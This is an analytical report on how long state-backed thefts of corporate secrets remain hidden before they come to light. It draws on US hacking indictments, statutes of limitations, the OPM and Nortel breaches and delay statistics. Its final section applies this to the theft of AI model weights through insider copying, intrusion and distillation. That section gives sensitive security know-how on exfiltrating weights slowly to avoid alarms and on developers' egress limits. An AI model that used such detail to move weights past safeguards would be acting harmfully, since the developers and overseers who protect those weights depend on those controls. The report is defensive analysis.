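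Hinck and Maurer also believe that the first Trump administration inherited a "reservoir" of sealed charges, began releasing them in 2018, and had probably released most of them by 2020. If so, officials held some cases for a good diplomatic moment after the evidence was ready. But the two big Chinese indictments of late 2018 were each under seal for less than a week. Either the reservoir consisted mostly of charges against other countries' hackers, or it included finished investigations that prosecutors had not yet taken to a grand jury.

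An Iranian case is the best candidate for a diplomatic delay. Nima Golestaneh pleaded guilty to hacking a Vermont engineering company, and in January 2016 President Obama pardoned him as part of negotiations with Iran. That April, a grand jury indicted two more Iranians over the same scheme, which allegedly supplied missile guidance technology to Iran's military. The indictment became public in July 2017, under a new president. Officials may have been protecting the nuclear deal, but the dates fit equally well with prosecutors hoping that the two men would travel.

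### The legal clock

Section 3282 of the U.S. Code's *Chapter 213—Limitations* (2024) gives prosecutors five years from the crime to obtain an indictment or file an information, a similar charge that doesn't involve a grand jury. A criminal complaint does not meet the deadline. Some crimes have longer limits, including 20 years for stealing a major artwork, but the chapter has no special period for trade secret theft.

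The Congressional Research Service's *Statute of Limitation in Federal Criminal Cases* explains several ways around the five-year limit. The most useful in hacking cases is a conspiracy charge. Under the general conspiracy law, prosecutors must prove an agreement to commit a crime and at least one act to carry it out, and the five years start with the last such act. If hackers stole files in 2008 and were still carrying out the same plan in 2013, prosecutors could include the 2008 theft in a conspiracy indictment as late as 2018. The charges against the army officers could therefore cover the emails stolen from Alcoa almost six years earlier.

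The conspiracy must still be running, though. Covering up a finished crime does not normally restart the limitations period, unless concealment was one of the conspirators' original aims and the indictment charges it as one. Spies usually plan to stay hidden from the start, so prosecutors could argue that concealment was an original aim, but courts find it hard to distinguish such a plan from a later cover-up.

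Section 3292 pauses the statute of limitations while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad. Prosecutors must apply to a court before they obtain the indictment, and show that they have officially requested the evidence from a foreign authority and that it appears to be in that country. The pause begins on the date of the official request, ends when the foreign authority takes its "final action", and can last three years in total. If every foreign authority finishes before the original deadline, prosecutors gain six months at most.

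Prosecutors would ordinarily have until June 2021 to indict the hackers who copied blade designs from Northmere, the invented turbine company, in June 2016. If prosecutors asked South Korea for a server's records in June 2020 and got a final answer in December 2022, the clock would stop for 30 months and the deadline would move to December 2023. If the answer came in December 2020, before the original deadline, the clock would stop for six months and the deadline would move to December 2021. The longest possible pause would give them until June 2024, eight years after the theft.

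Prosecutors do use this power. An article by the law firm Steptoe describes a May 2019 indictment over an alleged campaign finance scheme in 2012 and 2013, for which two such applications had extended the time limit. Prosecutors can also misapply it. In *United States v. Meador* (Higginbotham, 1998), a trial judge dismissed the charges against three Texans as too late, and an appeals court then had to decide what counted as a foreign government's final action. None of the published accounts of the Chinese cases mentions a section 3292 pause, so it is unclear whether one added to any of the delays.

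Another exception pauses the time limit for bringing charges when a person is fleeing from justice, but it may not cover a hacker in Shanghai. Most appeals courts require proof that the person meant to avoid prosecution, although staying abroad after learning of a possible charge can be enough. Two require only that the person be absent. Relying on this exception is therefore risky, and prosecutors can avoid the risk by obtaining an indictment before the time limit expires.

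The statute of limitations stops running once the grand jury returns an indictment to the court, even if the court then seals it. Xu Zewei allegedly stole the Texas researchers' email in early 2020, so the ordinary five-year limit expired in early 2025, some months before his arrest in Milan. Prosecutors had already met the deadline with a sealed indictment in November 2023. Without it, they would have needed one of the exceptions, or a conspiracy charge that relied on his later hacking.

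Keeping an indictment sealed carries some legal risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts seem troubled by seals that give prosecutors a tactical advantage unrelated to preventing an escape. Sealing a charge to suit trade negotiations might raise that objection. The Constitution also protects defendants from unreasonable delay between indictment and trial, so someone arrested many years after being indicted could challenge the wait.

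Prosecutors may have been working to the five-year limit in these cases. Grand juries returned the indictments over the Westinghouse designs, the C-17 files and the Texas researchers' email between 44 and 55 months after the alleged thefts, all within 16 months of the limit. But three cases are too few to rule out coincidence.

### Does sealing explain the wait?

In most of the Chinese cases, little of the wait before publication came from charges sitting sealed in a court's files. Sealing made up about 1% of the wait for the Westinghouse designs, and 3% or 4% in the Siemens, Moody's and Trimble case. It accounted for a substantial share only in Xu's case.

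Cases from Iran and Syria look different. Hinck and Maurer's list has three long seals:

| Defendants | Filed | Unsealed | Seal time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nima Golestaneh | November 2013 | December 2015 | 24–25 |
| Two members of the Syrian Electronic Army | June 2014 | March 2016 | 20–21 |
| Two Iranians in the missile technology case | April 2016 | July 2017 | 14–15 |

The guess is right for Golestaneh. The hacking took place in October 2012, and prosecutors charged him about a year later. Two more years, roughly two-thirds of the total delay, passed before the case became public. During that time, Turkish police arrested him and Turkey sent him to the United States.

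The most likely explanation for the difference is the chance of an arrest. Prosecutors had little reason to keep charges sealed against Chinese army officers who were never going to visit a country that would extradite them, but a freelance or contract hacker might travel to one on holiday. This can't fully explain the difference, since the Syrians and the two Iranians in the table were still free when their charges became public. But it does mean that a short median seal time, drawn mostly from Chinese cases, is a poor guide to how long prosecutors would keep charges sealed against a thief they hoped to catch.

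### Is it worth charging people who will never be arrested?

Arrests are so rare that lawyers and researchers disagree about whether publishing such charges does any good. The answer affects the delay, because prosecutors who want only an arrest should keep the charges secret until they can make one, while prosecutors who want publicity have little reason to wait.

Carlin argued for making charges public. In a talk the week of the 2014 charges, reproduced in Lawfare's *John Carlin's Speech at Brookings*, he presented counterterrorism as the model. He cited two terrorism cases that had taken more than a decade and still brought the defendants to justice. In his 2016 article, he described charges as one part of a strategy that also included sanctions, trade measures and diplomacy. His main evidence was a September 2015 agreement in which Presidents Obama and Xi said their governments would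 not hack to steal trade secrets that would help their companies compete. Two months later, the G20 countries accepted norms on state behaviour online. Carlin admitted that nobody yet knew how far China would keep its word.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department lawyer, thinks the policy has failed. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) argues that keeping a few people from traveling could hardly outweigh benefits to China worth billions of dollars. Goldsmith and Williams point out that the 2017 and 2018 indictments allege hacking after the 2015 promise. Many sources reported a drop in Chinese commercial hacking after the agreement, which Goldsmith and Williams attribute to hackers hiding their tracks better and to Xi's campaign against officials and soldiers who hacked on the side.

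They also think the charges may do harm, because each one shows other countries that the United States has suffered a large theft and done little about it, which could encourage them to try. Each one also reveals something about American surveillance. They concede that they can judge only the public record, and that secret operations or the trade war might be having effects they can't see. Williams repeated the criticism after the Equifax charges, calling the indictments "a hopelessly anemic response" in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*.

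The critics have the stronger argument on deterrence. Prosecutors have continued to allege new Chinese hacking, up to the attempt on the Senate in March 2026. The size of the earlier drop is much less certain, because Chinese hackers may have become harder to detect. Some of the later rise may also reflect better American detection, a possibility Goldsmith and Williams acknowledge.

Hinck and Maurer accept that charges have not deterred states, but they think critics are using the wrong test. Their own test is mainly whether charges disrupt hackers' work. In 2017, for example, prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers and two criminals over the hacking of Yahoo. Police arrested one of the criminals, Karim Baratov, in Canada, where he lived, and a US court sentenced him to five years. After US, British and Dutch authorities named several Russian military intelligence officers in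 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat used the names to find 305 possible colleagues in a vehicle register. That December, 12 allied governments joined the United States in condemning the APT10 hacking. In *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Bund (2020) also argues that recent charges have several purposes and are meant for audiences beyond China's leaders.

The evidence for disruption is still thin. Hinck and Maurer acknowledge that nobody has followed up what happened to most of the people charged, and that governments may keep any disruption secret. They expect each new set of charges to have less effect as foreign states get used to them. Charges can also backfire. The Russian company Concord Management contested its indictment in court, which a company can do through lawyers without anyone risking arrest. *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S.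 to Prosecute Them* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) describes the Justice Department's later decision to drop charges against two Russian companies as a new problem for the strategy.

Their advice is to unseal charges as soon as possible, while the information is still useful. That would shorten the public's wait only by the time charges spend under seal, which is already short in most Chinese cases. Goldsmith and Williams's argument, taken to its conclusion, could make the wait much longer. If the government had disclosed only the thefts it could punish, the public might never have learned that the Westinghouse designs were stolen.

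### What the 2026 extradition changes

Italy's extradition of Xu in April 2026 strengthens the case for waiting to publish indictments. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said after the arrest that his office had been "waiting years to bring Xu to justice," according to the Justice Department. If prosecutors had published the indictment in 2023, Xu probably would not have flown to Milan.

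It does little to answer Goldsmith and Williams, because losing one contractor does little harm to the Chinese government. *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, says the United States has convicted only one extradited Chinese intelligence officer on hacking charges. Even that count may be too high, because FDD probably means Yanjun Xu, an officer extradited from Belgium in 2018, and Hinck and Maurer say his charges did not involve hacking.

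FDD also says prosecutors often struggle in economic espionage cases because they have to prove that the defendant was working for Beijing. The charges against Xu Zewei largely avoid this problem. They cover wire fraud, unauthorised access, damage to computers and identity theft, none of which requires proof that he worked for a foreign government, so prosecutors could convict him even if they lost the argument about the Ministry of State Security.

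The arrest may lengthen future delays. It gives prosecutors a recent example of a long seal that led to an arrest, and many of the companies now accused of hacking for China employ civilians who might travel. Other contractors may stay home in response, and seals would then last longer and produce fewer arrests. A trial or a detailed plea agreement in Xu's case might also reveal when he obtained the researchers' email.

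## What can charged cases say about intrusions nobody has revealed?

The median wait of 53 months comes from intrusions that US prosecutors chose to make public, which are not a random sample. Some kinds of theft rarely lead to charges, and these may stay hidden for more or less time than the kinds that do.

### How prosecutors pick cases

Prosecutors have charged hackers more often for stealing from companies than for ordinary spying on governments. Hinck and Maurer wrote in 2020 that all the charges against Chinese hackers up to then had involved economic espionage, meaning spying on companies for commercial gain. Intrusions into government networks often brought no public response. In 2014 US officials discovered an attempt to hack unclassified networks at the White House and the State Department. Investigators traced it to hackers linked to the Russian government, but officials would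 not say so publicly because they saw the attempt as traditional espionage, according to SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a republished Washington Post report.

A country's share of charges depends on whom investigators watch and whom prosecutors decide to charge, as well as on who steals. FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019) quotes John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, as saying that 90% of the economic espionage cases his department had charged in eight years involved China, "which means the rest of the world isn't doing it". But if the FBI put most of its effort into Chinese hackers, the figure could be 90% even if other countries stole a good deal.

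The line between commercial and ordinary spying is also disputed. The emptywheel blog post *The Bullshit Excuses for Not Retaliating for OPM* (2015) points out that the 2014 charges against Chinese army officers covered spying on opponents in trade disputes, which the United States does too. The preference for charging commercial spying also seems to have weakened. The charges announced in March 2025 included the hack of the US Treasury. *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare* (Friedman, 2026) argues that prosecutions and sanctions, once occasional responses, are now "core instruments" of American power. Delays in cases from the 2010s may therefore reflect a different mix of thefts from delays in cases from the 2020s.

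A charge also needs a defendant. On 8 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized seven internet domains allegedly used by hackers working for Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company. The department said the hackers had broken into about 20 Taiwanese universities, but it announced no criminal charges and identified no individual defendants, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*. A count of indictments alone would miss these alleged intrusions. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the accusations as politically motivated, and the company had denied similar accusations in 2025.

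Finally, prosecutors need evidence they can show in court. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), and by 2020 nobody had been charged over it. Hinck and Maurer think this was partly because a public trial could expose the agency's methods.

### A breach without a charge

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, disclosed two breaches that affected more than 22.1 million people. Hackers had taken the personnel files of current and former federal employees, and the records of people who had applied for security clearances, which included fingerprints and health and financial details. According to Nextgov's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026), the agency discovered the hack in 2015, but the intrusions had begun at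 least a year earlier.

By July 2015 the Obama administration had decided not to blame China publicly, although officials said privately that the evidence left little doubt it was responsible. Officials told the Washington Post that making the case in public would reveal how US agencies gather intelligence. They also worried that China would retaliate if they charged its intelligence officers, and one asked, "Are they going to start to indict NSA guys?" Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said he would have stolen the equivalent Chinese records "in a heartbeat".

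Diplomatic timing may also have discouraged a public accusation. The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack* reported that China was taking part in the final talks on Iran's nuclear programme that July, and President Xi was due in Washington in September. National Security Advisor John Bolton made the first explicit public accusation in 2018, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances. China denied it.

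Prosecutors came closest in the case of Yu Pingan, a computer teacher from Shanghai. US authorities arrested him at Los Angeles airport on 21 August 2017 and accused him of supplying malicious software to hackers. The software included Sakula, a rare program for controlling computers remotely, which security researchers had linked to the OPM breach. MeriTalk's *Chinese National Arrested for Supplying Malware Connected to OPM Breach* (2017) noted that the complaint did not mention OPM.

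Yu pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking. In February 2019, after 18 months in detention, a judge sentenced him to time served and let him go home. Reuters' *Malware broker behind U.S. hacks is now teaching computer skills in China* reports that prosecutors never accused him of taking part in the OPM breach, so his conviction is not evidence of who carried it out. China's Foreign Ministry said it had "no understanding" of his case.

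The judgment named some of Yu's victims, including the chip company Qualcomm, the games company Riot Games and a defence firm, Pacific Scientific Energetic Materials. Hinck and Maurer had listed the case as involving three unnamed companies. The alleged hacking ran from April 2011 to January 2014, so the companies went unnamed for at least five years. The public court filings still do not disclose what the hackers took. Riot Games said it had lost no data.

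Researchers also linked Sakula to the attack on the health insurer Anthem and the alleged thefts of jet-engine technology. Prosecutors charged people over both but had charged nobody over OPM by 2020, according to Hinck and Maurer, and Nextgov's May 2026 account mentions no charges since. Prosecutors seem to have treated the cases differently because Anthem and the engine makers are companies, while OPM is a government agency.

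The public still learned of the OPM theft in the same year that the agency discovered it. The agency had to warn the 22 million people whose records were stolen, and it could not warn that many people without making the theft public.

### A decade inside Nortel

Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, had fewer people to warn. In February 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers, apparently working from China, had been inside its network since at least 2000. They had used seven passwords stolen from senior executives, including the chief executive, to download technical papers, research reports, business plans and emails. The Journal's source was Brian Shields, a 19-year Nortel employee who led its internal investigation. He said the hackers "had access to everything", according to *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012), a news report on the Journal's findings.

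Shields said that he discovered the breach in 2004 and that Nortel did too little to stop further attacks, which continued on and off until the company filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Datamation's *Chinese Hackers Suspected in Long-Term Nortel Breach* gives these dates and reports that the Chinese government denied involvement, calling cyberattacks "transnational and anonymous".

If Shields is right, the earliest thefts stayed out of public view for 11 or 12 years, more than twice the median for the charged cases. Nortel did not notice the hackers for about the first four years, and some people at the company then knew about them for seven or eight years before the public did. When Nortel later sold itself off in parts, it did not tell prospective buyers about the hack, Shields said, according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Snooped On Nortel For Years*. Buyers might have offered less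 for research that someone else already had.

None of these reports mentions a criminal charge, and Nortel does not appear in Hinck and Maurer's list of cases. The story came out because a former employee talked to a newspaper after the company had collapsed, and it might never have come out otherwise. The account relies heavily on him, though he was in a good position to know.

The typical wait would be shorter if it included breaches that victims announced promptly, as OPM did, and longer if it included thefts that victims noticed but kept secret. The five-year limit on most federal charges also excludes some long delays, because prosecutors usually cannot charge a theft that nobody noticed in time. When the stolen material is a company's own research, the missing cases probably resemble Nortel more than OPM.

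A longer list helps only a little. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes 30 hacking campaigns that the US government has attributed to foreign states, whether or not anyone was criminally charged. But the list still includes only campaigns that someone discovered and that the government was willing to blame on a state.

### The share that ever comes out

Suppose we could list every theft of company files by a foreign state, including those that nobody has noticed. Let p be the share of these thefts that ever become public. Among those that do, let F(s) be the share that become public within s years of the theft. F(s) starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as s increases.

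A theft becomes public within s years only if it is one of those that ever come out and it also comes out in time. The chance of that is p × F(s). The chance that the theft is still hidden after s years is therefore

**1 − pF(s)**

Suppose that of 100 thefts, half will ever become public (p = 0.5), and 60% of that half will do so within four years (F(4) = 0.6). After four years, 30 thefts are public and 70 are hidden. Of those 70, 20 will come out later and 50 never will, but an outsider can't tell which are which. However long we wait, the hidden share cannot fall below 1 − p, which is 50% here.

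We can learn something about F from charged cases, because we can measure the delay in each one, but almost nothing about p, because we don't know how many thefts the cases came from.

### Why recent thefts seem to come out quickly

Even F is hard to estimate, because we can measure a delay only after it has ended. Statisticians call such data right-truncated. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) explains the problem using people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. That group includes people who fell ill on 20 March if they died within about 16 days, but people who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within about five. The average time from symptoms to death therefore looks shorter than it is, especially for people who fell ill recently.

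The same thing happens with thefts. Suppose, for illustration, that thefts which eventually become public take five years on average to do so, and that each one still hidden has the same chance of coming out every month. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of these thefts revealed within s years is F(s) = 1 − e^(−s/5). For thefts committed exactly two years ago, F(2) is about 33%, so two-thirds of those that will eventually become public are still hidden. The ones already public have an average delay of only 11 months, so anyone who looked only at those would greatly underestimate the five-year average.

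The problem is worst when the number of events is growing, according to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, because a larger share of them are recent. If state hacking is increasing, the delays observed in charged cases will be too short for the same reason.

A recent theft can only have shown a short delay so far. The thefts described in the QTFY advisory, one of the charged or seized cases, took place in May 2024. By early October 2026, no theft from that month could have shown a delay of more than 29 months, whereas the delay for the Westinghouse designs, stolen in 2010, could have been more than 16 years.

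The usual correction compares each delay only with the delays we could have seen. Let f(t) be the chance that a theft which eventually comes out does so after a delay of t, measured in months, say. If the theft took place a months ago, the chance of that delay, given that the theft is already public, is

**f(t) / F(a)**

Seaman and colleagues describe a method that multiplies these ratios across all the cases and finds the pattern of delays that makes the product largest. The division matters most for recent events. In the invented example, 96% of the thefts from 16 years ago that will ever become public already have, so dividing by 0.96 changes little. For a theft from two years ago, dividing by 0.33 triples the ratio. In effect, each known theft from that year counts as three that will eventually become public.

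The five cases with a usable theft date have an average delay of about four and a half years. If we assume that delays follow an exponential pattern and apply the correction, the best estimate of the true average rises to between 10 and 11 years. Most of the increase comes from the two most recent thefts, because their delays were close to the longest we could have seen. But five cases are too few for a precise estimate, and a true average of three years or a hundred years would also fit them acceptably.

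### Why the correction cannot give us p

More cases would narrow the estimate of F, but they would not help estimate p, the share of thefts that ever become public. The chance that a theft becomes public after a delay of t is p × f(t), and the chance that it is public by now is p × F(a). Because we only have data on thefts that are already public, we have to divide the first chance by the second, and p cancels out.

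Thirty public thefts could be 30% of 100 thefts or 90% of about 33. The delays would look the same in both cases.

Seaman and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, in which some delays are longer than the whole study period. They write that the share of cases with delays short enough to be seen "could theoretically be anywhere between 0 and 1", unless we have other information or assume a shape for the missing part. A curve that fits the observed delays well is little reassurance, because we can't check it against the longer ones. They suggest, for example, that COVID-19 patients kept alive for a long time by ventilators could form a separate group with much longer delays. Unnoticed thefts could also be such a group.

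Other fields have ways to address this problem. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) covers events such as insured losses, where an analyst must estimate how many have happened but not yet been reported. An insurer can usually expect a customer with a valid claim to make it eventually, so p is close to 1. But a hacker wants the theft to stay hidden, and the victim may want that too.

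### What two silent years are worth

How much we can learn from silence depends heavily on p, which we don't know. We can keep the invented five-year average and imagine 1,000 similar companies. Hackers robbed 200 of them two years ago and left the other 800 alone. Before any news, we would give each company a 20% chance of having been robbed.

Suppose that p is 0.3. After two years, the chance that a theft is still hidden is 1 − 0.3 × 0.33, or about 90%, so about 20 of the 200 thefts have become public. Of the 980 companies with no reported theft, the other 180 were robbed. Two years without news have therefore lowered our estimate for any one of these companies from 20% to about 18%.

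If p is 0.9, about 59 thefts have become public and 141 have not, so the estimate falls further, to 141 out of 941, or about 15%.

The table shows what happens if the silence continues. All the figures are invented, and all start from a 20% chance.

| Years without news | Theft still hidden, p = 0.3 | Chance of a theft, p = 0.3 | Theft still hidden, p = 0.9 | Chance of a theft, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
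| 2 | 90% | 18% | 70% | 15% |
| 5 | 81% | 17% | 43% | 10% |
| 10 | 74% | 16% | 22% | 5% |
| no limit | 70% | 15% | 10% | 2% |

If 90% of thefts are eventually revealed (p = 0.9), ten years without a disclosure is fairly good evidence that no theft happened. If only 30% are (p = 0.3), it is weak evidence, and waiting longer barely helps. Knowing the distribution of delays, F, perfectly would not change this. With p = 0.3, the estimated probability of a theft would still be 15% even if every theft that is ever revealed came out within two years.

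The example assumes that nobody reports a theft that never happened, but the Justice Department's corrected announcement about NASA showed that this is not always true. It also assumes that all thefts are equally likely to become public. A theft of personal records, which obliges someone to write to millions of people, is probably much more likely to become public than a theft of designs. Finally, the only evidence the example uses is the lack of public reports, and a company may learn far more by thoroughly searching its own network.

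### What could tell us about p?

To estimate p, we need a list of thefts that does not depend on anyone having revealed them. We could then check how many were already public.

Existing evidence allows this only for a narrower question: how many of a group's victims an indictment names. Mandiant counted 141 victims of the Chinese army unit in 2013, and prosecutors named six a year later. The indictment therefore named at most about 4% of the unit's victims, since Mandiant's count leaves out any it never found. This is not an estimate of p, because other victims may have come forward themselves or appeared in the press.

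The best lists of thefts would come from the thieves. Suppose, in another invented example, that a hacking company's leaked files list 40 thefts, all five years old, and that 12 of them (30%) were public before the leak. With the invented delays used above, 63% of the thefts that will ever become public should have done so within five years. Dividing 0.30 by 0.63 gives a p of a little under 0.5. The calculation has to use only what was public before the leak, because the leak itself reveals the other 28 thefts.

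Real leaks are harder to interpret. The leaked i-Soon files included a list of the company's contracts, which shows its customers rather than its victims. Files meant for customers may also contain exaggerations, as the reports by Su Bin's partners probably did. A commercial contractor that loses its own files may also be careless when it breaks into other people's networks, which would make its thefts easier to notice. A p based on its victims would then be too high for more careful groups.

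Seized records have a similar bias, because they come from hackers whom investigators found. The records also mix failed attempts with successful ones. The Tribune reports that the Integrity Technology affidavit lists a South Carolina power company and airports in Japan and Poland among the targets hackers scanned for weaknesses, but does not establish that the hackers got in. Counting such targets as hidden thefts would make p look too low. Records can also miss real thefts. APT10, for example, allegedly deleted many of its files as it went along.

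Government archives would probably be more complete, because an intelligence service has to keep track of what it has collected. But a service might not open its archives for decades, and even then it could withhold records of its most sensitive operations. The archives would also describe the hackers and defences of an earlier time.

Another approach would be to search a random sample of company networks for intruders, without relying on the thieves' records. Such searches can find intrusions the victim missed, as PwC's routine audit did with APT10. They work best while the hackers are still in the network. If the hackers left years ago and the network logs are gone, a search may find no trace of them.

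## How long could a theft of AI model weights stay hidden?

By mid-November 2026, no government or AI developer had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). That is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since the public learned of the theft of Westinghouse's reactor designs four years after prosecutors say it took place.

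With no confirmed theft of model weights to measure, an estimate has to start from the most similar incidents at AI companies. An engineer copied Google's files, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and US agencies accused Chinese companies of querying American models to copy them.

### An engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helps graphics chips run AI workloads efficiently. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), he copied confidential material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the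 software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, which a company needs to train a large model, but they did not include model weights.

A Beijing startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer soon after he began copying. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about the job offer or the company.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, to a second account. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him within six days. He said he wanted the files as a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Google did not search his network history until it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. The search turned up those uploads on about 29 December.

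Google took six days to notice one set of uploads by this employee and 19 months to notice another. Prosecutors say the PDF method helped him avoid immediate detection, but they don't explain why the December upload was easier to spot. Google already had the records that exposed him but needed a reason to look at them. An AI developer could likewise have evidence of a weights theft in its logs for a long time without knowing it.

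Google told the FBI within days, according to The Wire China, and agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. A grand jury indicted him on 5 March, and the FBI arrested him the next morning (Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024)). The court unsealed the indictment that day. The publication lag was 21 months from the first upload and 10 months from the last. Only 68 days of it came after Google found the old uploads.

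In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyer had argued that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese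 entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

This theft has been proven, but not that a state was behind it. Ding was an insider, so his case is a poor guide to a network intrusion. He used accounts in his own name and lived in California, so investigators didn't have to trace him through hacked computers in several countries. He was also careless. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology he had allegedly stolen. An intelligence service would have no reason to do that, and without the investor event Google might not have looked back through his history.

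### Two incidents at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the board, and told employees at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and no customer or partner information had been lost.

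The public learned of the intrusion at OpenAI 14 to 18 months after it happened. The company had noticed it within four months, so most of the delay was because it did not tell the public. The belief that no state was involved was also the company's own. OpenAI did not ask the FBI to identify the hacker, which is hard even for the FBI.

A case from 2026 moved much faster. On 30 September, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that investigators believe it had been there for about two days. Federal authorities arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October and accused him of planting it. The court unsealed the complaint on 13 October, about 15 days after the alleged planting. Los Angeles Times'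 *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia, which his lawyer says he had booked beforehand. The charge has not been tested in court, his lawyer disputes any suggestion of foreign espionage, and authorities have not publicly linked a foreign government to the device. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

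Ding and Alfozan both had flights booked, which gave investigators a deadline. Hackers who are already abroad give them none.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models, to make a smaller one that costs less to run. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent questions through resellers to hide who was asking.

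The agencies published their advisory on 8 September 2026, 20 to 23 months after they say the distillation began (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But the public had already heard such a claim by January 2025, when OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation it suspected came from DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. The White House made its own accusation that April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The earliest alleged copying therefore stayed hidden for a few months at most.

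The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, or they may have merged lists from different periods.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Chinese officials defended the technique as standard practice in talks with US officials, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

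Copying a model through its answers is also far easier to notice than a network theft. The developer receives every question and sends every answer, so it has a record of the copying. Anthropic says it often bans the accounts within two hours of a campaign starting, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Someone who steals the weights has to copy them only once and can then ask the model anything without the developer seeing.

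| Event | Start to detection | Start to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads | 19 months | 21 months |
| OpenAI messaging intrusion | under 4 months | 14–18 months |
| Copying through answers | unknown | about 0–3 months to the first accusation, 20–23 to the advisory |

### What makes weights different

Model weights are close to a finished product, so a thief with suitable chips and software could use the model within days of copying it. A stolen reactor design, by contrast, is useful only to someone who can build a reactor, which takes years and can't be done in secret.

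The thief also doesn't need to sell anything. US Steel suspected that hackers had taken its research partly because a Chinese rival began selling a similar steel. An intelligence agency that used a stolen model to write malicious software or sort through intercepted messages would put nothing on the market, and the developer's copy would still work normally.

The size of the files makes a theft harder to hide. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes, about 30 times the 65 gigabytes of C-17 data that Su Bin's partners claimed to have taken. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, but a transfer of that size might set off an alarm. A more patient thief could take ten gigabytes a day and finish in 200 days.

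According to Mandiant's figures, somebody usually notices spies sooner than that, but the groups using BRICKSTORM have stayed hidden for nearly twice as long. Compressing the weights before sending them would shorten the transfer but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

Some developers use the large size of weight files as a defence. Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, but said these measures were not designed to stop the most sophisticated attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), published by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to attacking the supply chain, and sets out five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand priority operations by the most capable states, and Nevo and colleagues thought reaching it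 would take years of further investment.

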